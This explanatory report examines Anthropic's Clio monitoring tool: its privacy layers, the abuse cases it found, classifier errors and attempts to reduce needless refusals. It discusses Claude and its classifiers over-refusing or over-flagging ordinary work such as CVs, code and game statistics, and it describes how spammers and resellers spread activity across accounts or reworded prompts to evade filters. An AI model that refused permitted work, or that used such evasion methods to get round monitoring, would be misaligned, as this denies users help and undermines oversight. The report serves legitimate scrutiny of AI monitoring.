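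The first API results were published on September 15, 2025. Appel and colleagues analysed a million API records from August 2025, from customers who accounted for about half of first-party API use. Each record was one prompt and Claude's response, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange. The study brought business data into published research, and for that data the audit's protection of organisations matters as much as its protection of individuals.

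The same report also broke down Claude.ai use by country and US state for the first time. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues had written that Clio "does not support analysis based on geography", and had listed this among the measures against misuse that threatened privacy or civil liberties. Appel and colleagues inferred locations from users' IP addresses and excluded traffic from services that hide a user's location.

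Countries and states are large, and the minimums of 15 conversations and five accounts removed the smallest groups, so a breakdown by country is much less intrusive than one by town would be. But it means one of the safeguards from 2024 no longer applies to Anthropic's published research. Appel and colleagues presented the geographic data as a new contribution to economics and didn't discuss the earlier restriction.

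Anthropic has since reported both kinds of data routinely. Its January 2026 Economic Index report again covered companies' use of the API and broke down Claude.ai use by country and region. For the June report, Anthropic sampled enough additional data to show how use changed from hour to hour, and included conversations from Cowork, its tool for handing office tasks to Claude.

The outside researchers in the 2026 pilot got a narrower selection of data, which came from people on the Free, Pro and Max plans and excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers. For the Claude Code study, Anthropic used only conversations from consumers who had agreed to let the company use their data to improve its models.

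### What outside experts changed

While developing Clio, Anthropic consulted experts on privacy, safety and civil liberties. Miles McCain led the discussions with civil society organisations. According to Tamkin and colleagues, the consultations led Anthropic to test Clio in more languages, explain its privacy mechanisms more clearly, and identify research topics that would be useful for AI governance. The experts also discussed the possibility of governments seeking access to the data.

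Testing in more languages is a meaningful change because errors in analysing Georgian or Hindi could lead to more unfounded suspicion of people who speak those languages. The paper doesn't name the organisations or report what they recommended, so readers can't tell what advice Anthropic turned down. None of the three results concerns who may see a safety run or when staff may read conversations.

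*Clio: Privacy-Preserving Insights into Real-World AI Use* also acknowledges that aggregated data can reveal something sensitive about a whole community, a risk the privacy layers don't remove. For example, a cluster might show that speakers of a minority language often ask about leaving their country. It could pass every threshold and score 5 in the audit, and still interest a hostile government.

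### Is the weaker privacy justified?

The case for turning off the two layers is strong if one accepts that Anthropic should enforce its rules at all, because the layers would hide operations like the 40 spam accounts. Also, staff were already reading conversations that classifiers had flagged. Clio can help them choose which ones to read, and it may spare some users a review by showing that a type of conversation is harmless.

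A drawback of safety runs is that they also process the conversations of people nobody suspects of wrongdoing. The 2024 election runs included conversations only loosely connected to American politics, and Tamkin and colleagues report that many were harmless uses, such as asking how a primary works. The thresholds and the audit were off, so these people's privacy depended on limits on who could see the results and when those viewers could read a conversation.

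Anthropic's publicity also emphasises research runs much more. The 2024 paper has "Privacy-Preserving" in its title, and the blog post introduces Clio with the statement that "only the higher-level clusters are visible to human analysts". Axios then reported that Clio anonymises and aggregates all the data it takes in. A reader could easily conclude that nobody at Anthropic can trace a cluster back to a user.

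Anthropic did disclose the difference. Tamkin and colleagues explain in the main text of the paper that safety runs omit the thresholds and the audit and can identify accounts. Anthropic's help page also says that staff can link the results to accounts, and the blog post says that enforcement may involve reviewing individual accounts, but neither mentions the omitted layers. The disclosure is a good answer to a charge of concealment but a weaker one to the complaint about emphasis, because few users will read the paper. All three sources describe access as limited to a small or restricted group, but none says how many people are in it, how often they run Clio for safety or how many conversations they read as a result.

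## What coordinated abuse and unforeseen misuse did Clio find?

Anthropic has published five examples of using Clio against misuse, all from 2024. In three, a suspicious cluster led staff to a group of accounts, which they removed. In the other two, staff used Clio to watch for misuse during risky periods, one after the launch of a feature that lets Claude operate a computer and the other before the US general elections. Tamkin and colleagues give each example at most a paragraph, and almost every detail comes from Anthropic.

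### Spam, role-play and resold access

In late September 2024, staff found a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Tamkin and colleagues describe the accounts as automated, with similarly structured prompts. No single request broke a rule, but investigators concluded that the accounts were acting together and removed them.

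The accounts were using the free version of Claude.ai, which may explain why there were so many of them. A free account can send only a limited number of messages, so a spammer who wants a lot of text without paying needs many accounts. The technology newsletter Platformer reported that the spammers had worded their prompts carefully, apparently to get past Anthropic's normal filters. Careful wording can work against a filter that checks one message at a time, but it does little to hide that many accounts are being used for the same purpose.

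Another large cluster came from many accounts that used Claude for sexually explicit role-play, all with the same complicated prompt structure. Investigators concluded that the accounts were coordinated and systematically breaking the rules, and removed them because of the coordination rather than the content.

Tamkin and colleagues don't explain how investigators established that these accounts were coordinated. A shared prompt structure is some evidence of coordination, but strangers could also have copied the same prompt from a forum. The investigators may well have had better evidence, such as signs that one person had opened all the accounts.

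In the reselling case, Clio showed that several accounts were sending a large amount of traffic that seemed to break certain policies. Staff investigated, found that the account holders were selling access to Claude without permission, and removed the accounts. Reselling makes other rules harder to enforce because one account may carry requests from many strangers, and Anthropic can't ban one person without cutting off the rest. Tamkin and colleagues don't say which policies the traffic seemed to break or what the conversations were about.

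### Why grouping by meaning helps

Tamkin and colleagues report that several of these groups used formats that simple string matching would have missed. String matching searches for particular sequences of characters, such as a banned word or a sentence repeated across many messages, so a spammer can avoid detection by changing the wording.

Suppose three accounts belong to someone who promotes a car-insurance website. One asks in English what people type when they want cheap cover. Another asks in Spanish for search terms for a motor-insurance page. The third pastes in a table and asks Claude to fill in the empty keyword column. The messages share almost no text, so a program that compares strings would treat them as unrelated. But Claude would summarise all three in English as requests for search keywords about car insurance, so Clio would probably put them in the same cluster.

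That cluster would also contain requests from any honest insurance brokers who had asked for the same help. Clio groups the requests so that somebody thinks to check, but staff would still have to examine the accounts to tell whether 2,000 requests came from 2,000 brokers or from one person with 2,000 accounts.

Grouping by meaning explains the role-play case less well, because those accounts shared a prompt structure, which a topic summary would normally leave out. Staff may have noticed the structure when they read the conversations, or they may have clustered them by prompting style instead of topic.

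Text-matching software can also find a repeated structure if its designers make it ignore the parts that vary. Tamkin and colleagues compare Clio only with "simpler" tools and report no test against a more capable text-matching system. Their claim is plausible for the keyword requests, but they haven't shown that finding the role-play accounts required Clio.

### Computer use after its launch

In October 2024, Anthropic released an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a desktop computer. Staff had tested the feature for risks but didn't expect to have thought of them all. After the launch, they used Claude to identify conversations where it operated a computer, then ran Clio on a large sample of them.

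Tamkin and colleagues report that the safety team used the results to understand the harms better, refine its safeguards and act against accounts. They don't name any clusters or describe the harms, because Anthropic restricted the results to a few authorised staff. Staff ran the exercise to look for unforeseen misuse, but outsiders can't tell whether they found any.

Anthropic did publish findings about computer use from a different tool. In February 2025, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues described a two-stage method in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*. A model first summarises each interaction (a prompt and Claude's response), which can contain images and run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, in a few hundred tokens. The summary records what the user wanted and what happened in the real world as a result.

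The model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually from one user, and writes a report on that user's overall activity. The report rates how harmful the activity seems and cites particular interactions, so a reviewer can check it against the originals. Staff give the model a list of harms to look for, but also tell it to flag anything else that is plainly harmful.

One of their examples is a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A user who has Claude click a button on a web page could be testing the page or committing fraud, and a single click doesn't show which. A report on hundreds of clicks by the same user might make the fraud obvious. But if the fraudster spread the clicks over hundreds of accounts, a report on any one of them could look harmless, and a tool that compares users would have a better chance of detecting the fraud. Sumers and colleagues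 likewise distinguish Clio, which gives a broad view across many users, from hierarchical summarization, which examines individual users in depth.

To check the method, staff compared summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough and 98% complete enough to assess harm. User-level reports were harder to evaluate because they contain more interpretation, but staff found them highly reliable in practice.

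The monitoring found little serious abuse. Claude regularly refused tasks that would have broken the rules, and the most harmful behaviour, apart from that of known red-teamers, was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, a harm staff had not explicitly listed. Sumers and colleagues don't say who made these attempts. Since they rank advertising spam as the worst behaviour by ordinary users, the attempts probably either came from red-teamers or turned out to be harmless.

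Even so, Anthropic wanted its monitoring to flag harms it hadn't listed, and this is a clearer example of that than any of the five Clio cases. Anthropic used both tools to monitor computer use but hasn't reported which one led to any particular ban.

### The months before the 2024 US elections

In *Preparing for global elections in 2024*, Anthropic predicted that people would use AI in ways its developers hadn't anticipated, and said it was building methods to spot these uses. Its staff worried about misleading content on a large scale, disinformation aimed at particular groups of voters, and impersonation of candidates or election officials. They also wanted to find harms beyond these.

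Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on the conversations Claude had identified as related to US politics, voting or the election. Some clusters looked suspicious, and after further checks staff removed some of the accounts behind them.

Much of the observed use was harmless, including requests to explain the American political system and to help with academic data analysis. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) reports that in about two-thirds of election-related conversations, people asked Claude to explain or analyse politics, policies, current events or data such as voting patterns. Others asked for teaching material about democracy or translations of election information. The same source reports that election-related activity made up less than 0.5% of use across all of Anthropic's products, rising to just over 1% in the weeks before the US vote.

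Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material. This is legal and common, but the Usage Policy prohibited it. Anthropic has since taken a more relaxed view. Its *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes tests in which Claude is supposed to help with legitimate requests, including creating campaign content.

Anthropic had already banned campaigning, as it had coordinated spam, explicit role-play and reselling. Clio helped staff find instances they didn't know about, but the published examples are all kinds of misuse they had already imagined. Tamkin and colleagues say that campaigning made up most of the election activity they removed. They don't describe the rest, which could include something more surprising.

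The absence of a reported disinformation campaign is only mildly reassuring, because Clio can't show that something wasn't happening, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge.

Anthropic took about 100 election-related enforcement actions worldwide over the year, including warnings and, for some repeat violators, bans. The company doesn't say how many of these resulted from Clio. The number may be much lower than 100, because Anthropic says the US election was the first for which it used the tool, and India, South Africa, Mexico, the United Kingdom and France had already voted by then.

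Some outside coverage gave Clio a larger role. Axios reported that Anthropic had used it to monitor queries about elections around the world in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with the company's own account. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, credited Clio with giving Anthropic deep insight into how people used its models for election information, and described the tool's first use in the US elections as "better late than never". Its praise relied on what Anthropic had published, so it isn't independent confirmation.

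### Who credits Clio in later reports

Anthropic has published several accounts of misuse since 2024. According to a blog post by Luca Vaudano, the company named Clio and hierarchical summarization as research behind its monitoring in its report on misuse detected in March 2025. In one of the cases, someone used Claude to develop malware, starting with a simple script generator and ending with a graphical program for producing malicious files that security software wouldn't detect.

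Hierarchical summarization seems better suited to that case, because one person's requests became more worrying over time. Clio would have been more useful if many accounts had been asking for similar malware. But Anthropic credits both methods for its monitoring as a whole, so readers can't tell which one first drew attention to a particular person.

Anthropic listed the two tools separately in an August 2025 post about its safeguards, which the programming site C# Corner retold in *Safeguarding Claude*. *Safeguarding Claude* describes "Claude Insights", evidently Clio, as privacy-preserving traffic analysis that informs safety improvements, and hierarchical summarization as the tool for detecting large-scale harms such as influence operations. This gives Clio a less direct part in catching abusers than it had in the 2024 examples.

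Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) doesn't mention Clio, by either its original or its new name, in the chapter on cyber operations. That chapter covers state espionage, data theft and extortion. Some attackers used stolen API keys, so their requests appeared to come from the keys' legitimate owners.

The same report describes influence operations where the investigation started or succeeded in other ways. Anthropic first identified a Russian operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner, which investigate Russian influence. A French advertising agency used Claude to write for about 70 fake news websites, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The websites looked independent, but investigators traced them all to a single operator account, so Clio's strength in comparing many Claude accounts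 would have added little.

Two other Anthropic sources describe its methods in general terms and don't name Clio. Its *Threat Intelligence* page lists detection tools, the enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources as ways it identifies suspicious activity. Its April 2026 election update credits automated classifiers and its threat intelligence team.

The closest later parallel to the reselling case came in February 2026, when Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (Fortune, 2026). The alleged purpose was distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* explains that AI companies get around Anthropic's ban on commercial access from China by using resellers,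 who spread the traffic over large networks of accounts on Anthropic's own API and other companies' cloud platforms.

The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so anyone looking at one account at a time might see nothing odd. Anthropic had promoted Clio in 2024 for this kind of problem. But SecurityBrief UK reported that Anthropic credited the detection to classifiers and behavioural fingerprinting, which recognises a type of user by patterns of activity. Anthropic's methods included ways of spotting coordinated activity across accounts.

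None of this shows that Anthropic stopped using Clio to look for abuse. "Detection tools" could include Clio, and a company has good reason not to tell abusers how it caught them. But the later cases are not evidence that Clio is effective unless Anthropic says it played a part in them.

### What the published cases leave out

The 2024 accounts contain very few dates or numbers:

| Case | Date given | Scale given |
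|---|---|---|
| Search keywords | Late September 2024 | A large cluster from many accounts |
| Sexual role-play | None | A large cluster from many accounts |
| Reselling | None | A large amount of traffic from several accounts |
| Computer use | After the October 2024 launch | A large sample of conversations; no figure for accounts |
| US elections | The months before the vote | About 100 enforcement actions worldwide in a year, not attributed to any one method |

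Anthropic also doesn't say how long any of the three networks had operated before staff noticed them. Clio may have helped staff catch the keyword accounts within two days, or it may have exposed a serious gap in the other defences only after six months, when the spammers had already got most of what they wanted.

Some of this information would be safe to publish. In the distillation case, Anthropic gave the number of accounts and exchanges, and said it had caught MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running. Anthropic could presumably give similar figures for the 2024 networks without explaining how to avoid detection.

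Anthropic also does not say whether it removed anyone by mistake in these cases, but it does publish totals for all bans. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million banned accounts from July to December 2024, with 36,000 appeals and 1,500 bans overturned, or about 4% of those appealed. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 11.4 million bans for January to June 2026, with 398,000 appeals and 42,000 bans overturned, or about 11% of those appealed.

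These figures cover every method of detection and every kind of violation, so they don't measure the accuracy of the Clio investigations. They also don't show how many bans were mistaken overall, because some people who lose an account unfairly will open another one or give up. In the role-play case, a mistaken ban was most likely for someone who had copied the shared prompt from the internet and had no connection to the other accounts.

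Clio's value also depends on what Anthropic would have caught without it. Anthropic told Axios that Clio had identified malicious uses that the company's top-down tools had missed. This claim is weakest for the reselling accounts, because counting messages per account would have shown their heavy traffic. It is somewhat stronger for the role-play network. A classifier could have flagged the individual conversations, since sexually explicit content was against the rules, but it might not have revealed that the accounts were connected.

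The keyword network is the best evidence for the claim, because a classifier would have had no reason to flag any single conversation. A system for detecting automated accounts might still have caught the spammers without examining what they wrote. According to C# Corner, Anthropic's safeguards included measures against fraudulent account creation and abusive automation by August 2025. Anthropic hasn't said whether it had such measures in September 2024 or, if it did, why they missed these accounts.

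## What did Clio show about classifier errors and needless refusals?

Anthropic has also used Clio to check its safety classifiers. In late 2024, staff compared the classifiers' flags with Claude's ratings of the same conversations and looked for subjects on which the two disagreed. The comparison suggested that the classifiers were flagging harmless conversations about CVs, programming and fantasy games, and failing to flag translations of sexually explicit text. Anthropic has published much less about Claude's needless refusals, although one of Clio's developers has described how the tool could help reduce them.

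### Comparing flags with concern scores

Tamkin and colleagues randomly sampled 500,000 Claude.ai conversations from October 31 to November 13, 2024, and had Claude give each one a concern score from 1 to 5. Their prompt includes an example for each score: a friendly chat about favourite films (1), a heated but civil political debate (2), a controversial discussion that could escalate (3), a conversation involving possible self-harm (4), and an explicit threat of violence (5).

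They then calculated the mean concern score and the flag rate for each cluster. For example, if the classifiers flagged 60 of the 200 conversations in a cluster with a mean concern score of 1.2, they are probably reacting to something harmless. If they flagged only 10 conversations in a cluster with a mean score of 3.8, they may be missing concerning content.

Clusters make these errors easier to diagnose. A single wrong flag could have many causes, but 60 wrong flags on one subject probably share a cause that an engineer can look for. But a cluster's average score can hide rare cases. If 990 conversations about recipes score 1 and ten about poisoning someone score 5, the mean is 1.04 and the cluster looks harmless.

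Across clusters, the Pearson correlation between mean concern score and flag rate was 0.71, on a scale where 1 is a perfect rising straight-line relationship and 0 is no straight-line relationship. A straight line based on one measure therefore accounts for about half of the variation in the other (0.71 squared is about 0.50). For example, both methods marked "ethically unconstrained" role-play as a problem and legal discussions as harmless. The remaining variation could come from mistakes by the classifiers, mistakes by Claude, or differences in what the two methods measured.

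The correlation of 0.71 measures how closely the classifiers' flagging rates tracked Claude's ratings across clusters, not how often the classifiers were right. If the classifiers had flagged half as many conversations in every cluster, the correlation would have been the same, even though they would have missed far more. Averages also tend to agree better than the individual cases behind them, so Claude and the classifiers probably agreed less about single conversations.

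Tamkin and colleagues published a chart with one dot per cluster. Possible false negatives are at the top left, where concern is high and flags are few, and possible false positives are at the bottom right. They left out clusters with a mean concern score below 1.75 to keep the chart readable. But the clearest false positives would have scores close to 1, so readers can't see how many thoroughly harmless clusters had high flag rates. They also don't say whether the 0.71 includes the omitted clusters.

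### The errors that Anthropic named

These are the subjects that Tamkin and colleagues name in their paper and blog post:

| Subject | Apparent error | Frequency given | Explanation offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVs and job applications | False positive | "Often" in the paper, "sometimes" in the post | Personal details, which are also common in tracking |
| Code for security, networking or web scraping | False positive | Several clusters; "occasionally" in the post | Resemblance to hacking |
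| Dungeons & Dragons combat statistics | False positive | "Often" in the paper, "sometimes" in the post | None |
| Choosing profile pictures and headshots | False positive | One cluster | None |
| Translations of sexually explicit text | False negative | "Often" missed in the paper, "sometimes" in the post | None |
| Novels with extreme sexual and violent content | False negative | 60% flagged | None |
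| Role-play with sensitive themes | False negative | 31% flagged | None |

Tamkin and colleagues don't give a rate for any of the false positives. The rate matters because a classifier that wrongly flags half of all CVs needs urgent repair, while one that flags 1% may not. One of their methods couldn't have produced a rate, because it clustered only the flagged conversations and picked out the clusters with low concern scores. Finding 300 flagged conversations about CVs this way wouldn't show whether there were 400 conversations about CVs in total or 40,000. The random sample does allow a rate for each cluster, but Anthropic published such rates only for the novels and the role-play.

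The explanation for CVs is plausible. The Usage Policy forbids targeting and tracking people. If a classifier had learned to treat dense personal details as a warning sign, it would flag a CV as readily as a stalker's notes about a victim. To avoid this error, it would have to recognise that job seekers are writing about themselves.

Programming is a harder problem because the same code can serve honest and criminal purposes. A script that lists the open connections on a server is useful to both an administrator and an intruder. After the security camera case, Anthropic couldn't safely tell its classifiers to ignore web scraping. A low concern score for a cluster of such code shows that most of it looks harmless to Claude, but some of that code may still be harmful.

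Tamkin and colleagues made up an example of Dungeons & Dragons text that could set off a false flag. It describes a paladin with a flaming greatsword, mostly in numbers, abbreviations and damage ranges, and ends with "Advantage against chosen target." Out of context, it is a text about weapons, injuries and a target. That vocabulary may have misled the classifiers, or perhaps they had seen little text in this clipped format and handled it badly.

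A false positive can deny a job seeker help if the classifier blocks the conversation. If it only flags the conversation, designated staff may still read it, including any CV the job seeker shared. Tamkin and colleagues don't say how many of the wrong flags led to either outcome.

### Why 31% flagged does not mean 69% missed

The two percentages for fiction are detection rates only if every conversation in those clusters broke the rules and deserved a flag. In that case, the classifiers would have missed 69% of the role-play and 40% of the novels.

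A cluster's flag rate, F, depends on three quantities:

F = p·s + (1 − p)·f

Here p is the share of the cluster's conversations that break the rules, s is the share of those that the classifiers flag, and f is the share of the harmless conversations that they flag by mistake. Tamkin and colleagues report only F. For the role-play cluster, many combinations of the other three would give 31%:

| Conversations that break the rules (p) | Share of those flagged (s) | Harmless conversations flagged (f) | Missed per 1,000 conversations |
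|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 60% | 2% | 200 |
| 100% | 31% | None to flag | 690 |

The cluster's full title is "engage in unconstrained fictional roleplay with sensitive themes", which could cover a story about grief or war that breaks no rule. Clio's titles also tend to reflect the most worrying conversations in a cluster, so p is probably well below 100%. p is probably higher for the cluster titled "write an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content", because the title describes material that Anthropic forbids. The unflagged 40% is therefore better evidence of missed violations, even though it is the smaller figure.

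Even a harmful request that the classifier missed might not have led to harm, since Claude may have refused it and Anthropic was running other classifiers that were not part of the comparison.

Staff could settle this by reading a random sample of the unflagged conversations in each cluster and counting the violations. If 20 of 200 sampled from the role-play cluster were violations, the classifiers would have missed about 69 per 1,000 conversations in that cluster (10% of the 690 unflagged). Tamkin and colleagues report no such count, although Anthropic's rules would have allowed one.

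### How far can Claude's score be trusted?

For this comparison, Tamkin and colleagues treat Claude's concern score "as the ground truth". But the score is an AI model's assessment, so a disagreement with the classifiers could mean that Claude's score was wrong.

Tamkin and colleagues tested the score on the same 200 conversations they had used to check Claude's summaries. Reviewers rated the conversations from 1 to 5, and the Spearman correlation between their ratings and Claude's was 0.84. Spearman's correlation compares only the order of the ratings, so it would have been perfect even if Claude had rated every conversation exactly one point higher than the reviewers did. Tamkin and colleagues reasonably chose a correlation because they use the scores to compare conversations.

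A bigger weakness is that the classifiers had already flagged half of the 200 conversations. Telling obviously harmless conversations from flagged ones is fairly easy, and it can produce a high correlation by itself. Suppose Claude and the reviewers both gave all 100 ordinary conversations a 1 and spread their scores for the 100 flagged ones evenly from 2 to 5, but agreed no better than chance about which flagged conversations deserved which scores. Their correlation would still be about 0.86.

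The real conversations were surely less tidy than this, since some of the flags must have been wrong. The result of 0.84 therefore probably reflects some finer agreement too. But it is weak evidence about the conversations that matter most here, those on which Claude and the classifiers disagree. A better test would have people judge 200 of those conversations without seeing either verdict.

Claude was also rating something slightly different from what the classifiers were supposed to detect. Its prompt was to rate how "concerning or potentially harmful" a conversation is, with no mention of the Usage Policy. Someone who seeks support while thinking about self-harm breaks no rule, but the conversation should get a 4 on the prompt's scale. A classifier that correctly found no violation would then look in the comparison as if it had missed one.

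The reverse could happen with a polite leaflet for a political candidate. Anthropic banned campaigning in 2024, and the sample's two weeks included the US election. Claude would probably give the leaflet a 1 or a 2, so a classifier's correct flag would look like a false positive.

It is also unclear which model gave the scores. Tamkin and colleagues name Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main text, but write in their appendix that Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller model, answered the questions about each conversation, including this one. If they tested one model and used the other for the 500,000 conversations, the 0.84 would not apply to the published comparison.

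Comparing Claude's scores with the classifiers' flags can only expose errors where the two disagree. If a drug dealer uses slang that neither Claude nor the classifiers recognize, the conversation gets a low score and no flag, so nobody has a reason to look at it. If both wrongly treat dark fiction as harmful, the cluster lands at the top right of the chart and looks like harmful content correctly flagged. These shared errors are more likely if both systems were trained on similar examples. People would have to read a random sample of conversations to find them.

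These doubts affect the false positives less than the false negatives. A request for help with a CV is clearly harmless, even without a precise score, and once staff know that the classifiers flag CVs, they can test for the problem directly with invented ones. Identifying false negatives depends more on how Claude and the Usage Policy separate acceptable from unacceptable content, especially in fiction.

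### Wrong flags and needless refusals

The errors Tamkin and colleagues name were all made by the classifiers. The researchers don't name any subject on which Claude itself refused too often, and they mention refusals mainly as a measure an analyst could use to colour the map of clusters. The Dungeons & Dragons finding is therefore evidence of over-flagging and doesn't show that Claude refused to help with the game.

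Users may find it hard to tell a classifier error from a needless refusal by Claude, because some classifiers stop a request before Claude answers it. In a 2026 statement that Willison quoted, Anthropic said that when its safeguards flag a request to Claude Fable 5 about developing advanced AI models, the request visibly passes to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic already handled flagged requests about cybersecurity and biology this way. API customers instead receive a refusal with a reason.

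Outside researchers have run into many refusals of this kind. *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models can simulate environments in text, recorded 3,696 refusals, all from four Claude models. For 3,674 of them, the stated reason was that the request had triggered restrictions on cyber content. Claude Fable 5 refused 80% of its items and Claude Opus 5.5 refused 41%. These counts don't show how many refusals were mistaken, but without the stated reasons, readers could easily blame Claude's training for all of them.

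*Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) found a pattern similar to the one with game statistics. Claude Fable 5.1 refused some prompts that contained lists of digits, again in the cyber category. It refused no requests when the researchers wrote forty digits compactly, but refused 44% when they put spaces between the same digits. This suggests that something other than a text's meaning can trigger a safeguard. The researchers saw no refusals from two other Claude models, or in four further sets of tests in November.

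After the release of Fable 5, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while the company adapted its classifiers to new threats, and that it was working to reduce them.

Whether a refusal is needless also depends on the rules the model is meant to follow. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) defines over-refusal as refusing a harmless task, however sensitive the material, and includes translation in its tests. By that definition, refusing to translate an explicit passage is over-refusal. Under Anthropic's 2024 rules, the refusal would be correct, and the company counted it as an error when its classifiers let such translations through. Any over-refusal rate should therefore be reported with a description of what the model was supposed to refuse.

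### Turning refused topics into training data

The best public account of how Clio might reduce over-refusal comes from the team's December 2024 video interview, which Willison partly transcribed. One team member explains that staff can look for clusters with high refusal or flag rates, decide that a cluster is "clearly an over-refusal", and add training data to make Claude "less refusally" on that topic.

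In rough outline, Claude would answer a question about each conversation, such as whether the assistant refused the request. Clio would then group the conversations by topic and calculate the share of refusals in each cluster. Suppose Claude refused 2% of requests overall but 35% of those in a cluster about which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. A staff member sees the high rate, reads the cluster's title and description, and concludes that people mostly want to avoid an accident.

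Anthropic then needs examples of better behaviour, which it creates rather than taking from users. The team member describes "hiring people to generate data in those domains" and producing synthetic data. Here, the writers might invent a parent cleaning a bathroom and a school caretaker labelling a cupboard, each with a helpful answer. Anthropic trains a later version of Claude on these examples. If the training works, the refusal rate on that topic should fall, and staff could run Clio again to check.

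This arrangement suits Clio's privacy design because only the topic passes from users to the training process. At the time, Anthropic did not train its models on users' conversations by default. Staff could learn that Claude was refusing questions about cleaners without using what any particular person had written.

But the topic is also a crude guide to what went wrong, because a refusal rate combines needless refusals with justified ones, just as a flag rate combines mistaken flags with correct ones. Some of the 35% might have asked how to make a poisonous gas in a neighbour's flat, and staff who saw only the title couldn't tell them from the worried parents. The new training data would then need to pair harmful requests with refusals and harmless ones with answers, or Claude might learn to help everyone who raised the subject.

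Clio's tendency to give clusters alarming titles makes this harder. The same conversations about cleaners could be titled "Request instructions for producing toxic gases", and a staff member who read that title would probably think the refusals were justified. This tendency is useful for finding abuse, but it could hide the over-refusals that Anthropic wants to correct.

Another weakness of synthetic data is that a model too cautious about a topic might write poor examples of how to discuss it. This probably also affected the harmful conversations that Claude wrote for the 2024 accuracy tests, and it could be a good reason to hire people as well.

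Training Claude to be more helpful wouldn't stop a classifier from flagging CVs, but the team member in the interview talks about refusals and flags as if they had the same remedy. The team member also describes this training as something staff can do, without naming a topic on which they had done it. In 2026, Anthropic described using a similar method against sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. Staff identified the situations in which Claude was most sycophantic and used them to create synthetic training data about relationship advice.

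### Later data on refusals

Anthropic has since published some Clio figures that include refusals. *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) examined 131,484 personal conversations from about 4.5 million on Claude.ai in April 2025. Claude pushed back in fewer than 10% of the conversations that involved companionship, counselling, coaching or relationship advice, usually for safety, such as when someone wanted dangerous weight-loss advice.

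"Pushing back" covers more than refusing. According to the study's appendix, Claude judged whether the assistant had pushed back against or refused to comply with anything the user had requested or said. If a user called themselves worthless and the assistant gently disagreed, that would count. The refusal rate must therefore have been below 10% too, but the study doesn't show how far below, or how many of the refusals were needless.

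Anthropic tested how well Claude could judge whether it had pushed back in about 100 conversations that users had agreed to share. Claude's answers matched those of human reviewers 89.8% of the time. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the conversations involved pushback, which makes the score hard to interpret. If only 10 of 100 did, a judge who always answered "no" would have been right 90 times. The conversations came from sources such as user feedback and bug reports, which may contain more refusals than usual. If they did, always answering "no" would have scored lower.

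A low rate isn't necessarily good, either. Anthropic suggests that it may let people discuss sensitive subjects without fear of judgement, but that constant support could also give them unrealistic expectations of other people. The same figure could therefore be used to argue that Claude should refuse less or that it should challenge users more.

The Oxford group in the 2026 pilot studied how users respond to Claude. In early results that Anthropic summarised, people were more likely to push back in conversations where Claude refused or disagreed. Needless refusals could explain this, but justified refusals annoy people too, and argumentative users may give Claude more to disagree with. Like the 2025 study, this one combines refusal with disagreement. Separating needless refusals from justified ones would take another question about each conversation. Claude would then be judging its own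 caution, and the 2024 accuracy tests didn't cover that kind of judgement.

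## What evidence shows that Clio changed enforcement, classifiers, policies or training?

Anthropic has said explicitly that Clio led it to ban accounts. It has also described one case, from April 2026, in which findings about how people use Claude shaped the training of two models. It has published the errors that Clio exposed in its safety classifiers, but no measurements showing that it fixed them. The evidence that Clio changed the Usage Policy is only circumstantial.

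If Clio showed that a classifier was wrongly flagging CVs, for example, the finding would make a difference only if someone on the Safeguards team saw it, an engineer changed the classifier, and the share of CVs wrongly flagged then fell. Anthropic's public statements mostly show that people with the power to act received Clio's results. They sometimes show that those people acted, but rarely what difference it made.

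### Enforcement

The firmest claim comes from the 2024 paper, in which Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio's insights "have led to concrete enforcement actions on our systems". They mean the spam, role-play and reselling accounts, which they say have been removed. Outsiders have only their word for this, but the claim is specific, and Anthropic also admits, according to Field, that its own classifiers had missed the spam network.

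The paper doesn't give the number of accounts in the three networks, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of its enforcement depends on Clio. If the networks had 10,000 accounts between them, they would have made up less than 1% of the 1.1 million accounts Anthropic banned in the second half of 2024. A small share could still matter if no other method would have caught those accounts.

In April 2025, Anthropic again credited Clio, this time along with hierarchical summarization and classifiers, with helping investigators find and ban the accounts behind several cases of misuse. In one case, scammers posing as hiring managers asked Claude to make their clumsy English read like a native speaker's. Many honest people ask for the same thing, so a topic cluster would probably have included both groups.

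Clio would have had a better chance of detecting an influence operation from the same period, though this is a guess. One operator used Claude to run more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook for paying clients, and Claude decided whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. Few other people ask for that, so the conversations could have formed their own cluster if there were enough of them.

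Anthropic added that each of these cases had informed its wider controls against misuse. In September 2026, it similarly introduced its latest misuse report by saying that staff had used what they learned from each operation to strengthen the company's safeguards. Neither statement identifies a control that changed, or distinguishes what staff learned through Clio from what they learned by other means.

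Clio may also have affected enforcement by changing what staff looked for. McCain told Field that the safety team used Clio's results to set priorities for the 2024 elections. Anthropic's removals are consistent with this, because most of the election activity it removed was ordinary campaigning, which Clio could easily have revealed. But the removals don't independently confirm it, because a team that looks for campaign leaflets will find more of them regardless of what else is happening.

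In August 2026, Anthropic said that when research runs produce clusters that show violations, its standard practice is to pass those clusters to the Safeguards team. It intends to do the same with future studies by outside researchers.

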